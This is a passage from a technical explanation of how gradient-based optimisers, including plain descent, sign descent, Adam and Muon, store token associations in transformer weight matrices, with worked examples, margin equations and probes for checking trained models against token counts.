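After the sign step, Japan retrieves Paris. The step lost the rare pair, which the plain gradient had stored weakly but correctly. With the original input embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a sign step with the same coefficients would have stored both pairs with a score of 1.4 each.

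Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, describe the general property behind this difference. If we rotate all the embeddings, the updates of plain gradient descent and Muon rotate with them, and every score stays the same. Sign descent lacks this property because the sign of an entry depends on the choice of axes. Their model has to combine a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital", to find the answer. When there are more subjects than relations, gradient descent learns the information about relations first. Sign descent learned both at the same time, learned relations much earlier, or learned subjects first, depending on the choice of orthonormal embeddings.

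*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* contains a theorem that compares the three methods by how far the worst-learned fact lags behind the best-learned one after one step. The theorem assumes K facts with orthonormal embeddings, divided into two groups of different frequency, and a step large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a chosen high probability. In the paper's experiments, 20% of the facts account for 80% of the data, so each common fact is 16 times as frequent as each rare one. With these frequencies, after a plain gradient step, a rare fact's correct answer leads the wrong ones by a sixteenth as much as a common fact's does. With 10,000 facts, bringing the common ones to a probability of 0.9 leaves the rare ones at about 0.0002, hardly better than chance.

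Muon brings all the facts to almost the same probability for any orthonormal embeddings. Sign descent does so only for some, such as embeddings whose nonzero entries don't coincide. For others, the worst fact's probability falls towards zero roughly as K^(-0.3), and this rate doesn't depend on how unequal the frequencies are. Here the choice of axes causes the inequality between facts, so predicting Adam's first write requires the individual entries of the embeddings as well as the token counts.

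Both kinds of normalisation are useful in a transformer. The input embedding table has one row per token, which resembles the one-hot case, and Kunstner and Bach cite evidence that Adam's benefit for language models comes largely from how it handles the first and last layers. Standard implementations of Muon use Adam for those layers and Muon for the matrices in between.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tests where this matters in a model with 160 million parameters. After 10,000 steps on web text, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. It was 3.59 with Muon on only the feed-forward matrices and the value and output matrices of attention, where pairs are probably stored, and 3.89 with Muon on only the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights. In a second experiment,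 the model answered questions about more than 200,000 fictional people whose frequencies followed a power law. With every optimiser, it answered almost perfectly about the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Muon did best, followed by Adam and then plain gradient descent with momentum.

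## Handling inputs that are sums of several embeddings

The counts so far are for a matrix that receives one token's embedding at a time. In a transformer, the matrix receives a sum from the residual stream. This sum contains the token's embedding, the outputs of earlier layers and, in many models, a vector encoding the token's position in the sequence. Lemma 2 of Bietti and colleagues gives the gradient for such inputs and shows which parts of the sum the first gradient step stores in the matrix.

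### Grouping the gradient by output token

Let h be the whole input vector at one position. The score of candidate k is u_k^T W h, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is still p̂(k|h) − 1[k = y]. The negative gradient at one position is therefore

Σ_k (1[k = y] − p̂(k|h)) u_k h^T

With single tokens, the next step was to group the positions by input. Sums of many vectors rarely repeat exactly, so the lemma groups them by output token instead. Let p(k) be the share of positions at which k comes next, and μ_k the mean input at those positions. The average of 1[k = y] h over all positions is then p(k) μ_k. The other term is the average of p̂(k|h) h, which we write as p(k) μ̂_k to match. The result is

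−∇L(W) = Σ_k p(k) u_k (μ_k − μ̂_k)^T

The formula has one outer product for each output token k, between k's output embedding and the difference of two averages, μ_k and μ̂_k. Here μ_k is the mean input when k is correct, and μ̂_k is the average over all inputs, each weighted by the model's probability for k divided by p(k). If the input h is a single embedding v_x, then p(k) μ_k equals Σ_x p(x, k) v_x, and the formula reduces to the one in Lemma 1.

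Now suppose that one part of the input, b, is independent of the label. Its mean b̄ is the same whichever token comes next. When W = 0, every probability is 1/N, and the contribution of b to the write for k is

(p(k) − 1/N) u_k b̄^T

A vector shared by every input carries no information about the label. Its contribution to the first write cancels if all labels are equally common, but unequal labels leave a remainder that can cause wrong predictions. Suppose the same vector b, of length 1 and orthogonal to the embeddings, is added to every input in the 100 training pairs made from "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". The first write pairs b with each output token, weighted by that token's column sum from the table of coefficients, such as 0.15 for "cat" and −0.05 for "on". These weights are added to the scores after every input. With η = 1, "on" scores 0.1125 − 0.05 = 0.0625 after "sat", but "cat"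 scores −0.0375 + 0.15 = 0.1125, so the model predicts "cat". It also predicts "cat" after "on". Adding b therefore reduces the number of main pairs readable after one step from all four to two.

The remainder shrinks in later steps as the model's average probability for each token approaches that token's overall frequency. Once they match, the uninformative part cancels for unequal labels too, provided the predictions don't vary with b.

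### A token plus a random position

Bietti and colleagues illustrate the lemma with an input h = v_y + r_t, where r_t is the position vector for a random position t among T positions. The correct output is y, and all N labels are equally likely. The matrix therefore has to map each token's input embedding to that token's output embedding, whatever the position.

The mean input when k is correct is v_k + r̄, where r̄ is the average position vector. At W = 0 the model gives every label a probability of 1/N, which is also its true frequency, so μ̂_k is simply the overall mean v̄ + r̄. The average position vector cancels in the difference, and one step gives

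W_1 = (η/N) Σ_k u_k (v_k − v̄)^T

With orthonormal embeddings, the correct output scores (η/N)(1 − 1/N), or about η/N, and each wrong output scores −η/N². For N = 65 and η = 65, these scores are 0.985 and −0.015. The matrix has no component along any position vector, so r_t does not affect the scores, and every prediction is correct.

This step assumes that the position vectors are exactly orthogonal to the token embeddings and that data is unlimited. Random position vectors are only nearly orthogonal, so r_t adds about as much crosstalk as one other token's embedding would, or 9% of the correct score at d = 128. With 131,000 examples and 256 positions, each combination of label and position occurs about 8 times, give or take 3, whereas each label occurs about 2,000 times. Chance differences in these counts give the position vectors coefficients only about 0.1% as large as the useful ones,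 so with this much data the overlaps between vectors matter far more than sampling noise.

The gradient step doesn't store position here because position doesn't help to predict the label. If one label occurred mainly near the start of a sequence, its mean input would contain more of the early position vectors, and the step would store them.

### The output matrix of an attention layer

An attention layer is a harder case because its output matrix receives a weighted average of many tokens. Bietti and colleagues study this with sequences of random tokens in which one token acts as a trigger. If "m" follows the trigger "r" in a sequence, "m" is also the correct next token when "r" appears again at the end. A different token may follow "r" in another sequence, so no fixed table of pairs can contain the answer. The model has to find the token after the earlier "r" and copy it. Copying requires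 the output matrix W to associate each token's input embedding with the same token's output embedding, as in the example with positions.

At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so the input to W is an average that gives each of the T tokens a weight of about 1/T. Most of these tokens have the same distribution whichever label is correct, so their contributions cancel in the difference between the two means. The position right after the first trigger doesn't cancel, because it always contains k when k is the label. It contributes (v_k − v̄)/T to the difference, so the useful coefficient is about η/(NT) instead of η/N. For N = 65 and T = 256, it is about η/16,640.

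The step also stores a second, spurious association. The first attention layer averages uniformly as well, and adds the result in remapped form to every position. From the place t_o where the output token first appears, each of these averages includes it, with a weight of 1/t at position t. With v′_k for the remapped embedding of k, the matrix after one step is

W = (η/(NT)) Σ_k u_k (v_k − v̄)^T + (τη/(NT)) Σ_k u_k (v′_k − v̄′)^T

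where τ is the expected sum of 1/t from t_o to T. If the output token appears halfway through a sequence of 256 tokens, τ is about 0.7. If it appears a tenth of the way through, τ is about 2.3, and the spurious coefficient is larger than the useful one.

The extra association could cause errors in the finished mechanism, where the position that holds "m" also holds the remapped embedding of the previous token, "r". The second sum would then give "r" a score τ times as large as that of "m". Bietti and colleagues suggest that training may remove the spurious association once attention focuses on the correct tokens.

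The model's predictions stay near chance even though the right pairs are in the matrix. If W received v_k alone, k would get the highest score. But W receives the average of T tokens, and each raises the score of its own output, so the correct token has no advantage over any other token that appears equally often. The trigger, which always appears at least twice, can even score higher, although it provides no information about the answer.

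The factor 1/T comes only from the uniform attention. In the gradient that *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) derives for arbitrary attention weights, each token's embedding is multiplied by its attention weight. If the correct token had a weight of 0.5 instead of 1/256, it would contribute 128 times as much to the write for the same prediction error.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) compares this attention matrix, which reads the average embedding, with a feed-forward matrix that reads the current token. In the training data, a fixed generic token follows the trigger with probability α, and the sequence's own output token follows it otherwise. After one gradient step from zero, the generic token leads all others by about ηα in the feed-forward matrix's scores, but by only about ηα/N in the attention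 matrix's. The attention matrix's lead is smaller because an average over a long sequence spreads its weight across N nearly orthogonal embeddings, so its squared length, and any score it produces, is of order 1/N. The attention matrix also needs a number of training sequences roughly proportional to N for a reliable lead, while the number for the feed-forward matrix hardly depends on N. Simple pairs such as "to the" are therefore likely to enter the feed-forward layer first.

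### How much data the averages need

Bietti and colleagues tested whether the useful signal is visible in a limited sample by estimating the attention output matrix after one gradient step, without training a model. They computed the mean input for each label k from sample sequences, subtracted the overall mean, and checked whether the difference had a larger inner product with v_k than with any other token's input embedding. Each batch contained 32 sequences of 256 tokens, with five random triggers per sequence and output tokens chosen uniformly. They varied the dimension and the number of batches. A handful of batches (tens of thousands of tokens) was enough to extract the signal from the noisy averages, and accuracy improved with the dimension.

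This accuracy measures what the matrix stores, but the model's predictions at that point would still be poor. The test is also somewhat easier than a real gradient step. Its averages contain only token vectors, not position vectors or first-layer outputs, so the spurious association can't arise. It also leaves out overlaps between output embeddings.

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of step with B examples and random embeddings. In its task, a special vector marks one token in a random sequence, and the label is a fixed one-to-one function of that token. Under uniform attention, the first step is the sum of a signal, noise and a bias. The signal has a coefficient of η/(NT), as before. The noise comes from tokens that happen to appear more often with a particular label. Its size in a single coefficient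 is about √(T/B) times the signal, or 16% for sequences of T = 256 tokens and B = 10,000 examples. The bias pairs the average input embedding with labels that make up more than 1/N of the sample. It is the remainder from the four-word example, and here it arises by chance even though the labels are equally likely.

Vural and colleagues follow this step with one step on the attention weights and another on the value matrix, then ask how large the model must be to recall everything correctly. For short sequences, d² only has to grow in proportion to N, which is the best possible rate up to logarithms. Long sequences need more dimensions or more data. In simulations with sequence length proportional to N, the required d² grew as N^2.02 with about N log N examples, and as N^1.42 with about N^1.5 examples. With N log N examples, d itself has to grow in proportion to N, so nearly orthogonal embeddings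 lose their advantage over orthogonal ones. The bias is the main obstacle in this model, and Vural and colleagues suggest that subtracting the mean from the token vectors might reduce it.

### Why attention learns after the output matrix

The attention weights come from key-query matrices, which combine into one matrix K that scores an earlier vector h_t against the current vector z as h_t^T K z. Bietti and colleagues show that the negative gradient at K = 0 is also a sum of outer products, (h_t − h̄) z^T, where h̄ is the average over the sequence. A step on K can therefore store which earlier tokens should receive attention from the current one. Each product is multiplied by the prediction error for a token k and by u_k^T W h_t, the score that the output matrix W would give k if it received h_t alone. The gradient is therefore zero if W is zero, and if W is random, the scores are small and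 unrelated to the correct answer. Once W has stored the right pairs, the score is large where h_t contains the correct next token, and the step shifts attention towards that position. Im and colleagues also find that the output matrix learns first when all matrices train together from small weights, with leading terms proportional to η in the output matrix, η² in the value matrices and η⁴ in the key-query matrices. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested this order on a simplified version of the trigger task with 50 tokens. Accuracy was 0.02, which is chance, after training only the attention weights and 0.16 after training only the output weights. One output step followed by one attention step reached 1.00, whereas one attention step followed by full training of the output weights reached only 0.26.

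### What a linear matrix cannot combine

A single matrix W can't treat a combination of tokens as a new item, even with perfect attention and unlimited data, because its output for a sum of embeddings is always the sum of its outputs for each one: W(v_a + v_b) = W v_a + W v_b.

Suppose a model has to classify "very good" and "not bad" as praise, and "very bad" and "not good" as criticism. Let f be the score that a word adds to "praise" minus the score it adds to "criticism". The first two phrases require f(very) + f(good) and f(not) + f(bad) to be positive, so the sum of all four numbers must be positive. The other two require f(very) + f(bad) and f(not) + f(good) to be negative, so the same sum must be negative. No matrix W can satisfy both conditions. Lemma 2 shows that gradient descent leaves W at 0 if the four phrases are equally common, because the mean input for both labels is half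 the sum of all four word vectors, which makes μ_k − μ̂_k zero.

Some combinations do work. Nichani and colleagues construct an attention layer that answers questions made up of a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital". The layer's value and output matrices store the sum of all possible answers for each subject and each relation. "France" might give a score of 1 to Paris and to the euro, and "capital" a score of 1 to Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi. Paris gets a total of 2 and the others get 1. The construction requires that different relations have no answers in common, and d has to grow with the number of answers stored for each token. It succeeds because only the correct answer gets a score from both the subject and the relation, whereas in the example with "not" and "very", each word is equally compatible with both labels.

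A feed-forward layer with a nonlinear function between its two matrices avoids the limit. Bietti and colleagues describe a version that takes the inner product of the input with the embedding of a whole combination, subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero. If the model rescales each sum of two orthonormal embeddings to length 1, the inner product with the stored embedding of "not bad" is 1 for "not bad" and 0.5 for "not good" or "very bad". With a threshold of 0.75, only "not bad" gives a nonzero result, which the second matrix can map to any output. Nichani and colleagues prove that such a layer can store a separate answer for every pair of subject and relation, with about as many parameters as facts, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof constructs the weights directly and doesn't show that gradient descent on the full transformer would find them.

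## Following the matrix after the first steps

The first update weights token pairs by their counts because the model starts by giving every next token the same probability. From the second step on, the model predicts some pairs better than others, which changes the coefficient p(x) [p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)]. Training changes the prediction error in brackets but not the frequency p(x), so we can follow the matrix by tracking the errors.

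### The second step of the four-token example

In the example with "the", "cat", "sat" and "on", one step with η = 10 gave the four main continuations probabilities of 0.927, 0.870, 0.599 and 0.355. The second coefficient of "the cat" is therefore 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.927) = −0.064, and that of "on the" is 0.05 × (1 − 0.355) = 0.032. A second step of the same size has this effect:

| Pair | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Score after two steps | Probability after two steps | True probability |
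|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the → cat | 0.275 | −0.064 | 2.11 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| cat → sat | 0.225 | 0.039 | 2.64 | 0.918 | 1 |
| sat → on | 0.1125 | 0.060 | 1.73 | 0.769 | 1 |
| on → the | 0.0375 | 0.032 | 0.70 | 0.458 | 1 |

The first step overshot on "the cat", so the second step erases part of what it wrote. The other three coefficients are now closer together. The largest of them was six times the smallest in the first write and is less than twice the smallest in the second. "Sat on" gets a larger coefficient than "cat sat", even though "cat" is the more common input, because the model still predicts "on" after "sat" rather poorly. This effect, in which a pair's coefficient shrinks as the model learns to predict that pair correctly, is called saturation.

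The scores no longer follow the order of the counts either. "Cat sat" now scores higher than "the cat", which occurs more often. The pairs "the sat" and "the on" change sign, from −0.075 in the first write to 0.036 in the second. Each continuation has a true probability of 0.10, but the model initially gives it 0.25. The first step lowers the model's probability too far, to 0.028, and the second raises it to 0.068. The average loss falls from 0.56 to 0.44; the minimum is 0.32.

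### The margin equation

Cabannes and colleagues solve the simplest case exactly. There are two possible outputs, the input embeddings are orthogonal, and each input has one correct output. Orthogonal inputs don't affect each other, so we can follow a single input x. With y for its correct output and z for the other one, its margin is

m = (u_y − u_z)^T W v_x

The model gives y a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which leaves a prediction error of 1/(1 + e^m). One gradient step therefore adds η p(x)/(1 + e^m) times (u_y − u_z) v_x^T to the matrix, and the margin grows by

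Δm = η c / (1 + e^m)

where c is p(x) times the squared lengths of v_x and of u_y − u_z. For orthonormal embeddings, c = 2p(x).

If the steps are small, we can treat training as continuous and measure time t as η times the number of steps. Then (1 + e^m) dm = c dt. Integrating from a zero matrix gives

m + e^m = 1 + ct

(The main text of the paper leaves out the 1, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

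While m is small, e^m is about 1 + m, and the equation reduces to m ≈ ct/2, which is p(x)t for orthonormal embeddings. Each step then adds about as much as the first, so the matrix is roughly the first write times the number of steps. Once m is large, e^m dominates the left-hand side and m ≈ log(ct), so the margin keeps growing, but each further unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

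The changeover time is proportional to 1/p(x) because p(x) and t enter the equation only as a product. The growth rate falls to half its initial value when 1 + e^m = 4. At that point m = log 3 = 1.10, the correct output has a probability of 0.75, and ct = 3.10, so t = 1.55/p(x). With η = 1, an input that fills 5% of positions reaches this point after 31 steps, and one that fills 0.1% reaches it after about 1,550. The counts already overestimate the margin by 10% at t = 0.4/p(x).

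Frequent tokens therefore leave the counting stage first, and rare ones catch up while the frequent ones slow down. The equation gives these margins for three inputs of different frequency:

| t | p(x) = 10% | p(x) = 1% | p(x) = 0.1% | Ratio of first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.098 | 0.010 | 79 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 0.79 | 0.098 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 5.28 | 2.90 | 0.79 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.60 | 5.28 | 2.90 | 2.6 |
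| 100,000 | 9.90 | 7.60 | 5.28 | 1.9 |

The first input is 100 times as frequent as the last, so if counts alone set the margins, the ratio between their margins would be 100 throughout training. Late in training, the *difference* between the two margins stays fixed instead, at log 100, or about 4.6.

The same slowdown appears in older kinds of associative memory. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) derives the cross-entropy gradient for a network whose neurons take the values 1 and −1. The gradient contains a Hebbian term and a term that depends on the margin. It decays exponentially for patterns that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin, so learning concentrates on the patterns with the smallest margins.

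### The same equation with a large vocabulary

With N orthonormal outputs and a zero start, all the wrong outputs for an input keep equal scores, as Cabannes and colleagues note. One margin is then still enough to describe each input, and the same derivation gives

(N − 1) m + e^m = 1 + N p(x) t

For N = 2 this is the previous equation. For large N, the first term dominates until e^m is about as large as N, so the margin follows p(x)t for much longer. With 50,000 tokens, the correct output reaches a probability of one half at t = 11.8/p(x), when the margin m is 10.8. The margin predicted from the counts at that time is 11.8, which is still within 10% of the true value.

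Suppose the frequencies of the 50,000 input tokens follow Zipf's law, and each input has a single continuation. At t = 1,000, the model gives that continuation a probability of at least one half for only the seven most common inputs. At t = 100,000, it does so for about 740. All the other inputs still have margins close to their frequency times t. The counting stage therefore ends input by input, starting with the most common, and the first-step prediction can remain accurate for a rare token long after it has failed for "the".

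All this assumes orthogonal embeddings. If the embeddings overlap, common inputs also affect a rare token's scores, possibly more than the token's own count does.

### Where the scores settle when the next token is uncertain

Most tokens in ordinary text have several continuations. The loss is convex in W, as Bietti and colleagues point out, so gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches the global minimum. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the gradient there is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives the scores at the end of training:

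u_y^T W v_x = log p(y|x) + a constant for each x

Early scores are proportional to p(x)p(y|x), apart from the baseline. The final scores depend on log p(y|x) and not on p(x). After "the", "cat" is eight times as common as "sat", so its score should end up log 8 = 2.08 higher. The first step with η = 10 made the difference 3.5, and the second reduced it to 2.50. If a much rarer word had continuations in the same proportions, its final scores would differ by the same amounts.

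One pair in this row never settles. "The" never follows "the", and softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so the score of "the" after "the" keeps falling. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyses this mixture of settled and unsettled scores. The vectors for the contexts are fixed, and gradient descent trains only the matrix that maps them to scores, which corresponds to W with one-hot output embeddings. The loss can come arbitrarily close to the entropy of the data, its lower bound, if two conditions hold:

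1. Some matrix gives every two tokens that follow the same context a score difference equal to the logarithm of their probability ratio.
2. Some matrix gives all tokens that follow a context the same score, and a score at least 1 higher than that of every token that never follows it.

Both conditions hold if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Gradient descent then splits the matrix into two parts. The part that compares tokens that occur converges to the finite solution of the first condition. The other part grows without limit, and its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution of the second.

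The growing part depends only on which tokens ever follow which contexts. After infinite training, two corpora with the same pairs but different counts would therefore produce the same final direction. But the growth is only logarithmic, so the finite part, which records the conditional probabilities, remains a substantial share of the matrix over any realistic amount of training.

Frequency still determines how long this takes. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study K facts with orthonormal embeddings, where a fixed share of the answers are replaced by random ones. If 10% of the answers for 100 facts are random, the correct answer has a true probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001, so every margin should end at log 901, or 6.8. For gradient descent, the loss on fact j exceeds its minimum by at least e^(−η p_j t) times (log K)², where p_j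 is the fact's frequency and t here counts steps. A fact ten times rarer may therefore need ten times as many steps to get equally close to the same end point.

The total loss falls slowly because the facts are learned at these different speeds. Li and colleagues divide the facts into groups whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent a > 1, and prove that the excess loss after T steps of gradient descent falls no faster than about T^(−(1−1/a)). For a = 1.5, this rate is T^(−1/3), at which halving the excess loss takes eight times as many steps.

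The most common input also limits the learning rate. In the proof, a step near the minimum multiplies the remaining errors in a fact's scores by factors that depend on η p_j, and the errors shrink only if these factors lie between −1 and 1. For the row of "the" in the four-token example, the same calculation gives a limit of η = 16.7, above which the scores oscillate instead of settling.

### Where they go when the next token is certain

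If an input has only one continuation, there is no finite probability ratio to match, and all its margins grow for ever. Cabannes and colleagues find the limiting direction for orthonormal embeddings. Divided by log t, the matrix approaches a multiple of

Σ_x (u_y(x) − ū) v_x^T

where y(x) is the correct output for x. This is the equally weighted Hebbian sum with centred outputs. Training thus starts from a Hebbian sum weighted by frequency and moves towards one in which every pair has the same weight.

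The loss shows the same levelling. For two outputs and a large margin m, the loss on input x is about e^(−m), or 1/(2p(x)t). Multiplying this by the input's frequency p(x) gives 1/(2t), so every input contributes equally to the average loss, however rare it is. Li and colleagues similarly prove that, for K facts without random answers, the loss on fact j is of order 1/(p_j t) and the average loss is of order K/t.

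Saturation doesn't slow training in this way with Muon, which sets all the gradient's singular values to about 1 and so keeps its updates the same size however small the prediction errors become. Li and colleagues show that this update stays close to the identity matrix in the space of the facts, so every margin grows by about η per step, and with η = 1 the loss on each fact falls roughly as K e^(−t). Reaching a small loss ε therefore takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. When some of the answers are random, Muon loses this advantage at the end of training, because steps that never shrink keep the loss about η² above its minimum.

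Weight decay also changes the end state. In the update rule for the coefficients, decay of strength λ balances the gradient when α_xy equals the current coefficient divided by λ. For two orthonormal outputs, the margin m then satisfies m (1 + e^m) = 2p(x)/λ. With λ = 0.0001, inputs with frequencies of 10%, 1% and 0.1% end at margins of 5.8, 3.9 and 2.1. Some dependence on frequency therefore remains indefinitely, although a hundredfold difference in frequency produces less than a threefold difference in margin.

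### Two inputs that overlap

Overlap couples the inputs. One gradient step changes the score of y after x by

η Σ_x′ Σ_k p(x′) [p(k|x′) − p̂(k|x′)] (v_x·v_x′) (u_y·u_k)

so every coefficient in the write contributes, multiplied by the overlap of the input embeddings and the overlap of the output embeddings. The errors in the bracket depend only on the scores. We can therefore run the whole of training on the scores alone, given the frequencies and the overlaps, without ever writing down W. Cabannes and colleagues treat the scores as a system of interacting particles for this reason.

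They work out the case of two inputs, each with its own output. The embeddings have length 1, the outputs are orthogonal, and the inputs have an inner product of c_12. Let p_1 be the frequency of the common input and p_2 that of the rare one. The margins change by

Δm_1 = 2η [ p_1/(1 + e^(m_1)) − c_12 p_2/(1 + e^(m_2)) ]

Δm_2 = 2η [ p_2/(1 + e^(m_2)) − c_12 p_1/(1 + e^(m_1)) ]

At zero, both exponentials are 1, and the first step gives the rare input a margin of η (p_2 − c_12 p_1). When c_12 p_1 exceeds p_2, the common token's write lowers the rare token's margin by more than the rare token's own write raises it. If c_12 is zero or negative, the two inputs don't compete, and one step gets both right.

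In an example with two pairs, Japan and Tokyo appear at 75% of positions and France and Paris at 25%, and the embeddings of the two countries have an overlap of 0.6. Since 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 is more than 0.25, the first step with η = 1 gives Japan a margin of 0.60 and France one of −0.20, so the model predicts Tokyo after France. The second step lowers France's margin to −0.24. By then the model predicts Tokyo after Japan with a probability of 0.72, and the coefficient of that pair has shrunk enough that the update for France and Paris has a larger effect on France's margin. That margin rises from the third step onward and becomes positive at the sixth.

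The count-based prediction is wrong here. Multiplying the first write by six would give France a margin of −1.2, but a rare pair with a negative margin after one step can recover without any change in the data, because the common pair saturates.

Larger steps make the initial loss worse. Cabannes and colleagues prove that after one step from zero the average loss is at least η (c_12 p_1 − p_2) p_2, which grows without limit as η increases. In the example with η = 20, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.00 even though the step follows the exact gradient, and the whole increase comes from France.

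In the long run, the average of the two margins grows logarithmically, while their difference approaches log(p_1/p_2), or 1.10 in the example. Orthogonal inputs give the same difference, so the overlap affects the path of training but not the final difference. At this point both pairs have equal coefficients, because the common pair's higher frequency exactly offsets its smaller prediction error. The second step of the four-token example had already moved a long way toward this point.

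Such a recovery is possible for larger sets of overlapping inputs only if the matrix has enough capacity. If some matrix can recover all the pairs, minimising the loss leads to one that does. This is because, as Barnfield and colleagues explain, scaling up such a matrix brings its loss towards zero, while any matrix that fails on even one pair has a total loss of at least log 2.

If no matrix can recover all the pairs, a matrix can have low loss without high accuracy. Cabannes and colleagues find examples with only three inputs in two dimensions where the matrix with the lowest cross-entropy gets the *most frequent* input wrong. In their two-dimensional setting, this kind of mismatch becomes typical when there are many more inputs than dimensions. In some runs, the matrix first stores the frequent pairs well, then loses them as the rare pairs begin to influence it.

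### Several steps with many more pairs than dimensions

No exact solution exists for thousands of overlapping pairs, but Kim and colleagues use saturation to build an approximation. They number the pairs by frequency, with p_i proportional to i^(−a) for a > 1, and suppose that after t steps the matrix recovers the first n_t of them. They then treat every recovered pair as having a probability of about 1 and every other pair as having a probability near zero. The recovered pairs drop out of the gradient, and the rest keep their full frequencies:

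−∇L(W) ≈ Σ_{i > n_t} p_i u_i v_i^T

Each step is then another first step on the pairs that remain. One plain step from zero recovers about d^(1/(2a)) pairs because crosstalk from the most common pair hides the rest. After that step, the most common pairs are no longer in the gradient. The strongest source of crosstalk is now pair number n_t, whose contribution to a wrong score is about n_t^(−a)/√d. Pair i stands out if i^(−a) is larger than this, which gives

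n_{t+1} ≈ d^(1/(2a)) n_t, as long as n_t is below d

Once n_t exceeds d, the many small contributions from all the remaining pairs together outweigh the one from the strongest pair. They add up to about n_t^(1/2−a)/d, and the same comparison gives

n_{t+1} ≈ d^(1/a) n_t^(1−1/(2a)), once n_t is above d

Muon weakens the strongest directions relative to the rest, which removes the first limit. It follows the second recursion from its second step on, and recovers about

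n_t ≈ d^(2 − (1 − 1/(2a))^t)

pairs after t steps. Both methods approach d², the number that the matrix can hold up to logarithms. For a = 1.5, the predicted numbers are:

| Steps | Plain descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^0.33 | d^1.33 |
| 2 | d^0.67 | d^1.56 |
| 3 | d | d^1.70 |
| 4 | d^1.33 | d^1.80 |
| 5 | d^1.56 | d^1.87 |

Plain gradient descent stays three steps behind Muon throughout. In general, it needs about 2a steps to store d pairs, while Muon stores more than d in one step. After that, the common pairs have dropped out of the gradient and its singular values are more even, so Muon gains little by evening them out further, and its advantage in this setting comes from the beginning of training.

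At d = 4,096, the rule for plain descent gives 16, 256, 4,096 and about 65,000 pairs after one, two, three and four steps. The rule for Muon gives 1.4 million pairs after three steps. This is more than twice the 628,000 allowed by the limiting load of 1/2, because the formulas leave out logarithms and constant factors.

Several parts of this account are heuristic. Kim and colleagues prove both recursions up to logarithmic factors, but only for a matrix updated with the simplified gradient, in which the prediction error switches from full strength to zero instead of declining gradually. Under true Muon steps, pairs just beyond number n_t can have any probability between 1/N and 1, and each of these probabilities depends on all the embeddings. Kim and colleagues only conjecture that the Muon rates hold for the true gradient. The proofs also cover only a fixed number of steps as d grows. They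 assume that each input has a single correct output, so the approximation has no counterpart to the overshoot on "the cat".

For plain gradient descent, the result requires a learning rate that rises steeply, in proportion to n_{t+1}^a, because the remaining pairs get rarer with each step. With a constant learning rate, the margins of rare pairs would grow only in proportion to their frequency, as in the margin equation. Kim and colleagues report that the rising schedule is numerically unstable, especially for large a.

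They tested the Muon rule with the exact gradient on 250,000 pairs, for several values of a and different numbers of steps. The fitted powers of d agreed well with the formula, except when a was small and there were many steps. In runs of up to 500 steps, the number of recovered pairs grew nearly as d². The switch is evidently accurate enough for the total, though crude for individual pairs. In a separate comparison with 100,000 pairs and a = 1.5, Muon was far ahead in the first few steps, and plain descent with the rising learning rate caught up later.

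With batches of B examples, the theorem's cap is still about B^(1/a) pairs, as it is for one step, because it treats each batch separately. Kim and colleagues expect (tB)^(1/a) to be a better limit over t steps, since pairs missing from one batch may appear in the next. In their simulations of 20 Muon steps with small batches, the number of recovered pairs stayed close to this limit, which is about 1,200 for batches of 2,048 and a = 1.5. With larger batches, the number levelled off below the limit.

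## Testing the prediction on trained transformers

Token counts predict the entries of an early weight matrix up to a common factor, so we can compare the prediction with a trained model without fitting any parameters. The comparison needs the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

### Two tables of pairs

The test uses a matrix W whose output goes directly to the scores, along with its input embeddings v_x and output embeddings u_y. For the output matrix of an attention layer, the input embeddings are the token vectors multiplied by the value matrix. At each checkpoint, computing u_y^T (W − W_0) v_x for every pair of tokens, where W_0 is the initial matrix, gives a table of N² scores.

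A second table, computed from the counts, contains the coefficient p(x, y) − p(x)/N for each pair. If the embeddings overlap, building a predicted matrix from these coefficients and computing its scores with the same embeddings makes the comparison fairer, because both tables then contain the same kind of crosstalk.

Cosine similarity measures the agreement between two tables by treating each as one long vector and dividing the inner product of the vectors by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for proportional tables and 0 for unrelated ones, so the learning rate and the number of steps do not affect it.

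The test also needs a baseline that uses overall token frequency alone. If the next token didn't depend on the current one, the coefficient of a pair would be p(x) [p(y) − 1/N]. In the example with "the", "cat", "sat" and "on", the table of these coefficients has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the real count table, even though it contains no information about which word follows which. So a similarity of 0.5 between a trained matrix and the count table would not be evidence that the matrix stores pairs.

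Cosine similarity can also stay high when the updates have changed greatly. After two steps with η = 10 in the same example, the accumulated scores still have a similarity of 0.96 with the count table. The second update alone has a similarity of 0.01, because it lowers the score for "the cat" and raises the scores for the rarer pairs. Comparing the *change* between two checkpoints with the counts therefore detects saturation much sooner than comparing the whole matrix.

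### The recall and divergence probes

Bietti and colleagues use two other measures. Their recall probe takes a list of pairs that a matrix should store and measures the fraction for which the correct output has the highest score. Their divergence probe passes each input embedding through the matrix alone, applies softmax, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting probabilities and the true ones. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The probe averages it over the vocabulary, weighting rare and common tokens equally.

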